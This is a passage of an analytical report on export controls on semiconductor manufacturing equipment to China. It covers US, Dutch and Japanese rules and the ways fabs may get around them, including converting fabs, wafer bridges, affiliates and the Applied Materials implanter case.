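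The US limits also separate immersion scanners by overlay. They use "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a scanner aligns a pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. Aligning patterns from different machines is harder, so the dedicated chuck figures are lower than those for a scanner's performance on a production line.

| Dedicated chuck overlay | ASML models | US treatment for China |
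|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Licence for any buyer |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Depends on the buyer and the use |

Both rows cover only scanners that can print features of 45 nm or smaller. A fab can still make 7 nm chips on a scanner just above the 1.50 nm line, so BIS backs up the list with rules on use.

### Footnote 5 and foreign-made tools

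ASML and Tokyo Electron make their tools outside the United States, so US rules apply to those tools only in certain cases, such as when American parts make up more than a set share of a tool's value. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

In December 2024 BIS extended this second rule to cover tools in the stricter group going to anyone in China. It also extended the rule to a much wider range of chipmaking equipment when the customer is a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gives this mark to companies that support, or could come to support, China's production of advanced chips.

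Under both, a single chip made with US equipment is enough to bring a foreign tool under US jurisdiction, and BIS concluded from supply-chain data that suppliers should presume any chip was made that way. In principle, this covers almost every modern chipmaking machine in the world, but because Japan, the Netherlands and other countries have exemptions, the rule affects suppliers elsewhere most.

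*License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility*, also from December 2024, lets suppliers ship less advanced equipment to certain listed fabs that do not currently make advanced chips. Only one company qualified at first. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. If the supplier learns that the use has changed, it must tell BIS within one business day. None of these duties apply to ordinary sales to unlisted mature fabs.

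### What Americans may do

Section 744.6 applies to people and companies rather than goods. A "US person", such as a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, needs a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Support includes servicing, and the rule applies even if the tools involved are entirely foreign.

After objections to the 2022 version of this control, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed it for Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries. An American engineer at a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker therefore faces much looser restrictions than one at a Chinese fab.

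### The same etcher, several customers

Suppose an American company sells an etcher from one of the low-level categories on the control list, which BIS leaves generally uncontrolled for China. It also sells ordinary tubing that is not on the list. What it needs depends on the customer:

| Chinese-owned customer | Etcher | Tubing |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced fab with a Footnote 5 listing | Licence, under the Entity List | Licence, under the Entity List |
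| Unlisted fab that the supplier knows is advanced | Licence, under section 744.23 | Licence, under section 744.23 |
| Unlisted fab that the supplier knows makes only mature chips | None | None |
| Unlisted fab whose node the supplier does not know | Licence, under section 744.23 | None |

The rules are harder to apply when a fab's plans are unknown than when its node is unknown. The provision on unknown nodes depends on whether advanced production "occurs" at the facility, so it does not seem to apply if a supplier knows that a fab makes only 28 nm chips today but does not know what it will make in three years. The supplier would need a licence only if it was aware of a high probability that the fab would use the etcher for advanced chips. Otherwise it can ship, and it is up to the fab to apply for a licence if its plans change. Few Chinese fabs would have a reason to apply, since BIS would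 probably refuse.

### Dutch and Japanese law

The answers could be different if the etcher came from Tokyo Electron. Unless it contained enough American parts, the US exemption for Japan would cover it and Japanese law would apply instead. Japan requires export licences for equipment on its own control list, and it added immersion lithography and other advanced chipmaking tools to that list on 23 July 2023. The requirement applies to exports to all regions, though Japan makes licensing easier for trusted partners than for China. A tool that is not on the list generally needs no licence, even if the customer makes advanced chips.

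Dutch controls also start from a list of equipment. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less outside the European Union. A year later the government added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Until then, the United States had claimed control over those two models when they were going to advanced logic fabs. It did so by removing the minimum share of American content that normally brings a foreign product under US rules. That claim lapses when the exporting country lists the equipment itself, so the Dutch decision moved licensing from the US government to the Dutch government.

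The Dutch change also made the licence requirement depend on the machine instead of its use, so ASML now needs a licence for these scanners even if the buyer makes only 28 nm chips. Dutch officials can still consider the buyer's plans when they decide on the application.

Both countries have end-use rules for unlisted goods, but these cover weapons and military uses. Neither has a counterpart to section 744.23 for commercial production of advanced chips. After the 2022 rule, one commenter complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that no ally had imposed similar controls on its nationals. BIS did not dispute this and responded by easing its control on US persons.

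The Dutch rules treat servicing the same way. They list software and technology for controlled machines as well as the machines themselves, so some service work on a listed scanner needs a licence. But they have no general ban on Dutch engineers helping advanced Chinese fabs, like the one section 744.6 imposes on many Americans. A fab that diverts an unlisted Dutch or Japanese tool to advanced chips may well break no law in the country the tool came from.

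### Industry's objections

Most of the complaints about clarity were requests for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to name the fabs making advanced chips. Several companies asked for a public list, which they said would save "untold hours" of investigation. They also warned that two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same customer, and the more careful one would lose the sale to the other. BIS replied that it generally shared their preference for naming companies on the Entity List and would add more as it identified them. But it would not treat any such list as complete, and suppliers would still have to investigate unlisted customers.

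The many Entity List additions of December 2024 partly met the request, but the difficulty remained. The list generally names companies, while section 744.23 depends on what happens in a particular building at a particular time. A list of fabs could also go out of date as soon as one changed its process.

Another commenter predicted that suppliers who could not classify a fab would either give up lawful sales or apply for licences they did not need and lose the business while they waited. BIS shared the concern but expected the problem to shrink as it published more guidance, as had happened with an earlier rule on military users. It also pointed out that companies can apply before they have an order and that licences generally last four years. These answers help a supplier that wants to comply and has time to plan, but they do not help it find out what a customer is making.

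A commenter also asked BIS to drop basic equipment from the part of section 744.23 that restricts help for Chinese toolmakers, since such equipment had generally needed no licence for China before October 2022. BIS declined, saying that this part does not restrict sales of basic equipment for making chips, only exports that help to develop or produce more chipmaking equipment, and that Chinese production of such equipment would erode its other controls.

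### Changes in 2026

The main rules of 2026 dealt with AI chips and left the provisions on chipmaking tools largely unchanged. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced controls on overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor the list of changes in law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), includes a change to the equipment controls.

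A broader rule would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. These affiliates could include mature fabs that are now treated as unlisted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027.

The November rule treats changes of use more explicitly than section 744.23 does. If a data centre starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after it has received its chips, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of combined computing power. Data centres that already supplied such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. For a fab that changes what it makes, the licence requirement follows only from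 the definition of an in-country transfer, and the chipmaking rule sets no deadline or reporting duty.

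## Changing what a factory makes without moving its machines

An AI processor fits in a suitcase and works once plugged into a server. The SemiAnalysis article *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that buyers in China could still find useful quantities of Nvidia's H100 processors despite the US ban, because traders were re-exporting them.

Large chipmaking tools are much harder to smuggle. ASML's newest EUV scanner, an extreme case, weighs about 150 tonnes and travels in some 250 crates. Immersion scanners are smaller, but they weigh many tonnes and rough handling can damage them. After delivery, the maker's engineers assemble the machine in the cleanroom, connect it to power, water and gas, and calibrate it until it meets its specifications. Because suppliers normally install their machines, BIS's guidance for exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*,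 lists a customer's refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance among the signs of planned diversion.

A chipmaking tool needs spare parts, software and regular servicing for as long as it runs. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, think that if the United States used its full powers to block sales and servicing, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, and perhaps unable to run at all. A smuggled scanner would lack this support from its first day. Smaller machines reach restricted buyers through intermediaries and the used market, but a company that can lawfully buy a tool for a fab that makes older chips has little reason to smuggle one.

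### An advanced process on an existing line

A fab can buy immersion scanners, etchers and deposition tools to make 28 nm chips and have the toolmakers install them. Its engineers can then develop a 7 nm process on the same machines. They order new masks and write new recipes, which are each tool's settings for gas flow, temperature and timing. Where the existing tools are not accurate enough, they add a few better ones. The fab can then alternate batches of 28 nm and 7 nm wafers on the same line.

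A small conversion occupies few scanners. TSMC's 7 nm process uses about 90 masks, so making 3,000 wafers a month with a similar process would take 270,000 exposures. A scanner running nonstop at 300 wafers an hour would make 216,000 exposures a month. Three scanners would be enough even at half that pace, if their overlay was good enough. The rest of the factory could go on making 28 nm chips.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may be making this kind of change in Shanghai. Four people told the news agency Reuters that its contract manufacturing business, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing a 7 nm process. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) carries the Reuters report, from March. Huali's website lists only 28 nm and 22 nm logic chips for the plant, Fab 6. The unnamed sources gave these details:

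- Research on the 7 nm process began at Fab 6 in 2025.
- Huawei worked with Hua Hong on the technology, according to three of the sources.
- SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker backed by Huawei, was among the domestic suppliers supporting the work. It had tested its equipment at a site in Shenzhen.
- Before the end of 2026, Huali aimed to have enough capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month, and it planned to expand later.
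- Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors that lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was using the line to make prototypes.

Hua Hong, Huali, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to Reuters. The planned output is small but would matter in China. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported that the country produces under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month, at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels and aims to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

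Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong developed the process or which major equipment suppliers were involved, so the case for diversion rests on inference. Fab 6 was already making 28 nm chips, so it had a nearly complete set of tools, and Chinese immersion scanners are so new that its scanners are almost certainly imported. Huali probably did not build a separate 7 nm line using only Chinese machines. But SiCarrier's involvement suggests that the process uses at least some Chinese tools, and no outsider has published a list of the machines.

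#### The letters of April 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several American toolmakers to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. One plant was Fab 6, and the other was Fab 8a, which does not appear on Hua Hong's website and which sources believed was still under construction. The toolmakers were believed to include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Other sources said Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

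The orders were is-informed letters, which impose a licence requirement on their recipients without a public rule. Under section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to advanced production, without having to show that anyone has diverted anything. Reuters' sources said officials believed that the two plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. The Commerce Department declined to comment and has not publicly accused Hua Hong of a breach. At the end of April, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

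The letters affect future deliveries more than the machines already in Fab 6. One of Reuters' sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or retooling for more advanced chips. Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from Chinese or other foreign companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters "overdue and welcome" but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

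#### When conversion breaks the law

Huali would break US law if it bought a tool covered by US rules to make 28 nm chips, then used it to make 7 nm chips without a licence. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines that change of use as a transfer, for which Huali would be liable.

The line between development and production is less clear. Section 744.23 applies to facilities where "production" of advanced chips occurs, but US regulations count prototypes and pilot runs as "development". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) confirmed that research fabs can be covered even if they do no volume manufacturing. A company then asked about a fab that made only prototypes, none of them for sale, and was not capable of serial production. BIS did not decide the point and invited the company to send more details. Unlike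 that fab, Fab 6 makes 28 nm chips in volume, but its 7 nm trials could raise the same question. Biren's prototypes would count as development. Companies that receive an is-informed letter need a licence whatever stage the work has reached.

A supplier's liability depends on what it knew when it shipped or serviced a tool. Toolmakers without a letter still have to judge for themselves. After the March report, an American company could hardly be sure that Fab 6 made only mature chips, and that doubt is enough for it to need a licence to supply listed equipment. Once a building counts as advanced, an American supplier needs a licence even to send unlisted technical instructions for repairing a tool there.

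Until then, suppliers can also improve the tools in a mature fab. In its 2023 answers, BIS treats an upgrade to an installed tool as "development" of equipment, which would normally need a licence. But a temporary general licence covers toolmakers based in the United States and allied countries, and BIS (2024) extended it to the end of 2026 for the less restricted types of equipment. An upgrade bought for better yields at 28 nm could therefore make a later conversion easier without the supplier breaking any rules.

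Much of the conversion could also be legal. US law does not prohibit a Chinese company from developing a 7 nm process, and the transfer rule does not cover Chinese tools or Dutch and Japanese tools outside US jurisdiction. FDD notes that ASML has continued to service installed machines in China and that Tokyo Electron has sold key inputs to Chinese firms.

### Neighbouring fabs that share the work

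Two fabs can also share the production of an advanced chip by moving wafers between them instead of tools. Suppose a restricted fab has enough scanners but too few deposition tools and etchers for multi-patterning. The fab next door makes 28 nm chips and can import both kinds of tool. The restricted fab exposes its wafers and sends them next door in sealed pods. The neighbour deposits and etches the sidewall films, then sends the wafers back. Every machine stays at the address on its import papers, but the neighbour's tools are now used to make the restricted fab's advanced chips.

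The best-known allegation of this kind concerns SMIC. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that a "wafer bridge" joined two of its fabs into what they described as one continuous cleanroom, with an automated overhead track that could carry wafers between them. By their account, one building made advanced logic and was on the Entity List, while the other could import tools because it ran only older processes.

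An image from outside can show that the buildings are linked, but not whether there is a track inside the link, whether wafers cross or what the second fab does to them. Patel and colleagues offered no direct evidence of restricted work in the second building and only asked, rhetorically, whether readers believed that SMIC shared nothing over the bridge. Chipmakers also join buildings for ordinary reasons, such as using spare capacity or sharing measurement tools. Suspicion is reasonable because a bridge makes sharing easy and hard to see, but nobody has publicly proved a breach.

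Patel and colleagues applied the same reasoning to neighbouring fabs with no bridge between them. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company that they linked to Huawei, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed chipmaker. Shenzhen Pensun, also unlisted at the time, had a plant next to SMIC. This evidence is weaker because wafers would have to move between the buildings by vehicle, and chip companies often build close together in industrial parks.

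#### The letters from Congress

The bridge soon became an issue in Congress. Michael McCaul (2024), who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* that BIS could refuse an item to SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, and then approve the same item for the fab connected to it. He described the two buildings as subject to different licensing policies, with the connected fab needing licences but able to get them, whereas Patel and colleagues had called it free to import.

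SMIC South's 7 nm chips are weaker proof of violations of US law than the "smoking gun" McCaul called them. CSIS had concluded that SMIC already owned nearly everything it needed for 7 nm because of its earlier 14 nm work. According to McCaul's own letter, BIS approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC in six months and denied fewer than 1 percent of licences. SMIC could therefore have made the chips without the bridge, using tools it had bought lawfully for that building, although using those tools for 7 nm could still have broken the terms of a licence.

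On 4 December 2024, Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that SMIC "could easily" use the link to transfer sensitive US technology between the two facilities, in violation of US law. He presented this only as a possibility. His only source for it was the SemiAnalysis article, which McCaul had also cited, so the three documents amount to one piece of evidence.

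Moolenaar also accused BIS of having created a new loophole two days earlier, in its December 2024 rule, for American companies shipping to fabs connected by bridges or tunnels. But the rule was stricter than BIS's earlier guidance. For a campus with both advanced and mature fabs, BIS had only told suppliers, in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), to take enough care to ensure their goods went to the unrestricted building. Under the 2024 rule, connected buildings count as one unless BIS clears the mature fab. Moolenaar may have been referring to this possible clearance.

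Moolenaar's criticism of SMIC's licensing is stronger. Section 744.23 excludes companies with a Footnote 5 designation because the Entity List already requires licences for them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts certain SMIC affiliates among the 16 companies with that designation. For those affiliates, the new treatment of connected buildings changes little, and the outcome depends on how BIS reviews each licence application. Moolenaar pointed out that BIS applied a presumption of denial to SMIC's Beijing operation but made an exception in Shanghai for items designed to produce 200 mm wafers.

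That exception is narrow. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* notes that the most critical tools exist only for 300 mm wafers, though some others can handle both 200 mm and 300 mm. Advanced chips are made on 300 mm wafers, which do not fit a machine built only for 200 mm wafers, even with a bridge.

The Commerce Department said only that it had received Moolenaar's letter and would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to BNN Bloomberg's *GOP China Panel Chair Slams US Chip Curbs for Huawei Loopholes* (2024). SMIC does not appear to have publicly answered the claim about the bridge.

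#### Who would be liable for shared work

A mature fab would breach US rules if it used a tool they cover to process advanced wafers without permission, because that changes the tool's end use. Carrying a half-finished wafer across a bridge to the fab does not itself transfer the tools there. The fab's operator would be liable, and could also be breaking the conditions of any licence under which it received the tool. If the buildings belonged to different companies, the one sending the wafers could be liable for helping to cause the violation.

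A supplier risks a violation if it ships to an unlisted mature fab with such a bridge without a licence or clearance from BIS, even if no wafer ever crosses the bridge. If the buildings are separated by a street and have no bridge, the same treatment does not apply, so the supplier would need some other reason for suspicion. Chinese companies can still build the bridge, send mature wafers across it, and share routine packaging or testing.

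### Moving tools between a company's own sites

A company with several fabs can order a tool for a mature site and later install it at an advanced one. The tool crosses no border after its first delivery, so customs does not check it again. Patel and colleagues thought this was even easier than using a wafer bridge, since a company could have tools delivered to a warehouse and then move them into any fab. They gave no example of a company doing this.

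They may be right about a tool still in its crates. To move a running tool, the company has to shut it down, clean it, take it apart, and then install and calibrate it again, losing production in the meantime. Experienced staff could probably do this for many etchers and deposition tools, but for an immersion scanner the company would normally want ASML's engineers, who would see the new address. Sending a new tool through a warehouse avoids the dismantling, but someone still has to install it. BIS's list of warning signs includes vague delivery dates, out-of-the-way destinations and a freight forwarder named as the final destination, all of which might apply to such an order.

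The regulation on in-country transfers covers a change of use even when the owner stays the same. BIS guidance describes these transfers more narrowly, as "from one person to another person", which would seem to leave out a company moving its own property, but the regulation is the binding text. A company's organisation also matters, because subsidiaries can count as separate users. ICPA's *Intra Company Transfer* (2009) noted that companies with several subsidiaries in one foreign country must sometimes seek authorisation for transfers between them.

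For a basic American etcher that starts in an unlisted company's 28 nm fab, the rules work out as follows:

| Destination in China | What changes | Licence for the move |
|---|---|---|
| Another 28 nm fab of the same legal entity | Neither user nor use | None |
| A 28 nm fab of an unlisted sister company | User | None |
| A 7 nm fab of the same legal entity | Use | Yes, under section 744.23 |
| Any fab of a sister company with a Footnote 5 mark | User | Yes, under the Entity List |

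If the original export needed a licence, the licence's conditions may also restrict the first two moves. The company that moves the tool without a required licence is liable, but the supplier is liable only if it knew of the move when it shipped, installed or serviced the tool.

McCaul also wrote that Chinese law lets the government compel the transfer of any item, even where the transfer would violate US law, so officials could order another company in China to hand its tools to SMIC South. He cited no case of this happening. A company that received such an order would have to break either Chinese or US law, and its fabs, staff and most of its property would be in China.

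## Buying through other companies, other countries and the used market

A restricted chipmaker can also obtain tools through a buyer, shipping route or parts dealer that hides their final destination. US rules cover many of these purchases but work only if the supplier or the authorities find out who is behind the order.

### New companies without a listing

Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019. A newly founded chipmaker starts off the list even if it plans to make chips for Huawei, and BIS has to notice the company and gather evidence before adding it. BIS eventually listed several chipmakers that US officials or analysts had linked to Huawei:

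| Company | Founded | Listed | Longest time it could buy while unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW | 2021 | December 2022 | Less than two years |
| SwaySure, a memory-chip maker | 2022 | December 2024 | Less than three years |
| SiEn (Qingdao) | 2018 | December 2024 | About six years |

Shenzhen Pensun, the company with a plant next to SMIC, was also added to the list in December 2024. Nearly all of PXW's unlisted period came before the end-use rule of October 2022, so suppliers could generally sell it basic American equipment whatever chips it planned to make. The rule was in force for the last two years that SwaySure and SiEn were unlisted, but suppliers can judge a new fab only by its plans because it hasn't started production.

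These listings do not prove that Huawei owned the companies or that their tools made chips for it. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS quotes this standard in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

### Companies with listed owners

After BIS added SMIC and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials kept shipping products to unlisted SMIC affiliates, according to the same order. BIS did not charge the company over those sales. At the time, a listing applied only to the companies it named.

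BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies hold at least 50 percent, as BIS (2025) summarised it. Indirect holdings count, and so do the combined shares of several listed owners. From the explanation by Kharon, a firm that researches ownership and sanctions risks, the rule would work out as follows for an unlisted Chinese fab:

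| Who owns the fab | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two listed companies with 25 percent each | Yes |
| A holding company with 50 percent, itself half-owned by listed companies | Yes |
| A listed company with 49 percent and an unlisted one with 51 percent | No, but the listed owner is a red flag |
| An unlisted city fund, with a listed company buying every chip | No |

In the second row, the listed companies' stake in the fab works out at only 25 percent, but the rule still covers the fab because the calculation starts afresh at each level of ownership. The last row shows a larger gap, because the rule depends on ownership, not on control or on who buys the chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, state-owned companies provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

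The rule also added a red flag about uncertain ownership. If a supplier knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, it must find out how much, and it needs a licence if it cannot. This resembles the requirement for fabs whose node is unknown. The red flag would not apply to a supplier that does not know a listed owner exists, so a front company with a well-hidden owner could still buy equipment.

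The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that China suspended new restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets after the same talks. BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China, according to Kharon.

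Until then, majority-owned affiliates can buy on the same terms as other unlisted companies. A supplier that knows its goods are going to an affiliate should still check that the listed company will not receive them. A sale to an affiliate acting as a front for its owner would probably breach existing rules, and the end-use rule for advanced fabs still applies. But the suspension gives affiliates 14 months to buy tools, with plenty of warning that the opportunity may end.

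### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

Applied Materials' sales to SMIC are an unusually well-documented case of restricted tools reaching a Chinese chipmaker through another country. The company admitted the conduct, and BIS set out the details in its order.

Applied Materials built the main modules of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020 it began planning for possible restrictions on customers like SMIC. Under a new "dual-build" process, the Gloucester plant would start making the modules after SMIC placed an order, then send them to a subsidiary in South Korea with the parts needed to finish them. Workers there would complete and test the modules and ship them to China. Some modules needed no work in South Korea and were only stored there until shipment.

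On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring licences for many shipments to SMIC because of the risk of military use. The next day, a manager at the company told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December. Applied Materials applied for licences to ship directly, but feared that competitors would take the business while it waited. It stood to lose implanter sales of $112–150 million a year, and estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it over $1 billion a year. SMIC pressed for quick delivery because the lack of implanters was delaying an expansion at one of its Beijing subsidiaries.

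Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million, through South Korea. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth $3.9 million each. The 56 violations involved equipment worth about $126 million in total.

The company's trade compliance group had concluded that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, a test customs authorities use to decide where goods come from. The group gave great weight to the hours of labour done there. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block if a shipment passed the group's checklist. If the implanters had really been foreign-made, US rules would generally have applied only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value.

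BIS answered that the export regulations contain no such test. Production had begun in the United States to fill SMIC's orders, and virtually all the parts came from Gloucester, so the equipment was still American and the 25 percent threshold did not apply. BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the law but found that it had set up the process to keep selling to SMIC.

In *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticised BIS for rejecting Customs' substantial transformation test without offering a clear standard to replace it. BIS's reasoning covers finishing work done abroad with "little or no" foreign parts, but it does not settle what happens if a factory in South Korea buys half the parts locally. For SMIC companies with a Footnote 5 mark, the question has mattered less since December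 2024, because even an implanter made entirely in South Korea would probably need a licence if it contained a chip made with US equipment.

Under the settlement, Applied Materials agreed to these terms:

- It would pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the shipments and the maximum the law allows, according to BIS.
- It would audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027, send BIS the results and make annual certifications.
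- It would face a three-year ban on exporting, which BIS suspended on condition that the company paid and completed the audits on time.

The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company. BIS announced the settlement in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the last attempted shipment.

Applied Materials needed a licence because SMIC was listed, even if the implanters would make only the oldest chips. BIS made no finding about which chips SMIC produced with them. Applied Materials knew throughout that SMIC was its customer, and investigators could trace the sales through the company's emails and order records. A purchase through a front company might leave the supplier with no such records.

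In June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV scanners had reached China, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. The claim remains unproved, and Liu (2026) reported in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that the rumour met with ridicule. If true, it would be smuggling rather than a change of use, since the Netherlands has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019.

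### Used machines and spare parts

American tools remain subject to US rules when they change owners, wherever the tools are. If a fab in Malaysia sells a used American etcher to China, it needs a licence whenever the original maker would. But the fab may sell to a dealer who has not yet found a final buyer, and the toolmaker may never hear of the sale.

If a fab outside the European Union sells a used Dutch scanner to China, the machine does not leave EU territory, so the sale does not need a new Dutch export licence. Conditions in the original licence, the law of the selling country or US rules on foreign-made tools may still restrict the sale, but authorities can enforce them only if someone notices it.

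Dealers can also dismantle an old scanner and sell its parts. Parts such as a wafer stage or a sensor are far easier to ship than a complete scanner, and a fab that already has a working machine can use them without installing another scanner.

### Upgrading older scanners

In late 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading ASML immersion scanners with parts from secondary markets. Much of the work concerned fabs that rely on the NXT:1980i to make 7 nm chips, according to OODA Loop's *China Boosts AI Chip Output by Upgrading Older ASML Machines*. The fabs, including some run by SMIC, had obtained wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems, some of them from dismantled machines outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts, according to Tom's Hardware's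 *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*.

The wafer stage holds and moves the wafer beneath the lens. A better stage can move faster, vibrate less and position the wafer more accurately, which improves both output and overlay. Small gains add up when a chip needs many exposures. Van den Brink forecast 34 lithography steps for 7 nm without EUV. If misalignment independently spoiled 1 percent of chips at each step, about 71 percent would survive. An upgrade that halved the loss at each step would raise that to about 84 percent.

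Upgrades could also weaken the overlay limits in the export rules. A fab that improved an NXT:1980i to a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less would have a scanner as accurate as those that need a licence for export to any buyer in China, even though nobody had exported one. The published accounts give no measurements, so it is unclear whether any fab has done this.

New stages and sensors help fabs get more good chips from a process they can already run. They do not change the wavelength of the light or the numerical aperture of the lens, so a 7 nm process still needs the same number of patterning steps, which add cost and delay.

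Working on these machines without the maker's help is also risky. TrendForce (2025), citing a report in The National Interest, said that Chinese engineers had damaged an ASML DUV machine while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask ASML for help. The story relies on unnamed sources, and taking apart a machine to copy it is harder than replacing a stage, but it suggests that skilled people can fail at this work.

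Whether an upgrade is legal depends on the parts used and who installs them. ASML may provide basic maintenance but faces limits on upgrades that improve performance. Tom's Hardware notes that a replacement part is hard to tell from an upgrade, especially if a third party installs it. An American part sent to an advanced fab would normally need a licence, as would many kinds of help from an American engineer. A Chinese engineer could install a Chinese-made stage without breaking US export rules, provided nothing in the stage made it subject to them. The reports do not establish that any particular upgrade was illegal.

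### Buying before a rule takes effect

Chinese fabs can lawfully buy many tools before a restriction begins, and they have often had time to do so. After the United States imposed controls in October 2022, Japan took nine months to follow and the Netherlands took eleven. The Dutch government waited another year before adding the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its controls. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a congressional hearing that even then the Dutch government still let certain Chinese firms buy equipment such as the NXT:1980i to make mature chips.

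According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China bought more than half of ASML's dry lithography systems in both 2023 and 2024, and more than half of its immersion systems in 2024. The committee said Chinese companies were aggressively acquiring DUV equipment that only particular firms were barred from buying. Some of this equipment may have gone into new fabs for mature chips rather than stockpiles. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen, which fits either explanation, because demand would drop after a round of construction or stockpiling.

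According to *Lithography War*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on lithography (@lithos_graphein, 2026), the MATCH Act, which is attached to the Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. That gives fabs another reason to buy early. About 350 advanced lithography tools are already running in Chinese fabs, according to the essay. A similar figure appears in the headline of Shilov (2026), *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, along with a claim that 270 ASML scanners can make 7 nm chips. The two counts may come from the same source. If most of the machines are running, "stockpiled" is misleading, since it suggests they are in storage.

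If 270 scanners really are capable of 7 nm work, China could have enough of them to reach its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month without importing any more. By a rough calculation, that target would need about 83 scanners, and China's reported output of under 20,000 wafers a month would need fewer than 17. This assumes 90 exposures per wafer and scanners running nonstop at half their rated speed, as in the earlier example of a small conversion. The real numbers would be higher, because machines stop for maintenance and 5 nm-class chips need more exposures.

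Early buying makes later investigations harder because tools with very different histories can end up side by side. Suppose investigators find a basic American etcher making 7 nm chips in an unlisted Chinese fab in 2026. Whether the fab needed a licence under section 744.23 depends on the etcher's past:

| History of the etcher | Did the fab need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Bought in 2021 and used for 7 nm chips ever since | No, because its use never changed |
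| Bought in 2021 for 28 nm chips and switched to 7 nm in 2024 | Yes, for the change of use |
| Bought in 2021, stored, and first used for 7 nm chips in 2025 | Depends on what the fab originally bought it for |
| Bought in 2024 for 28 nm chips and switched to 7 nm in 2025 | Yes, for the change of use |

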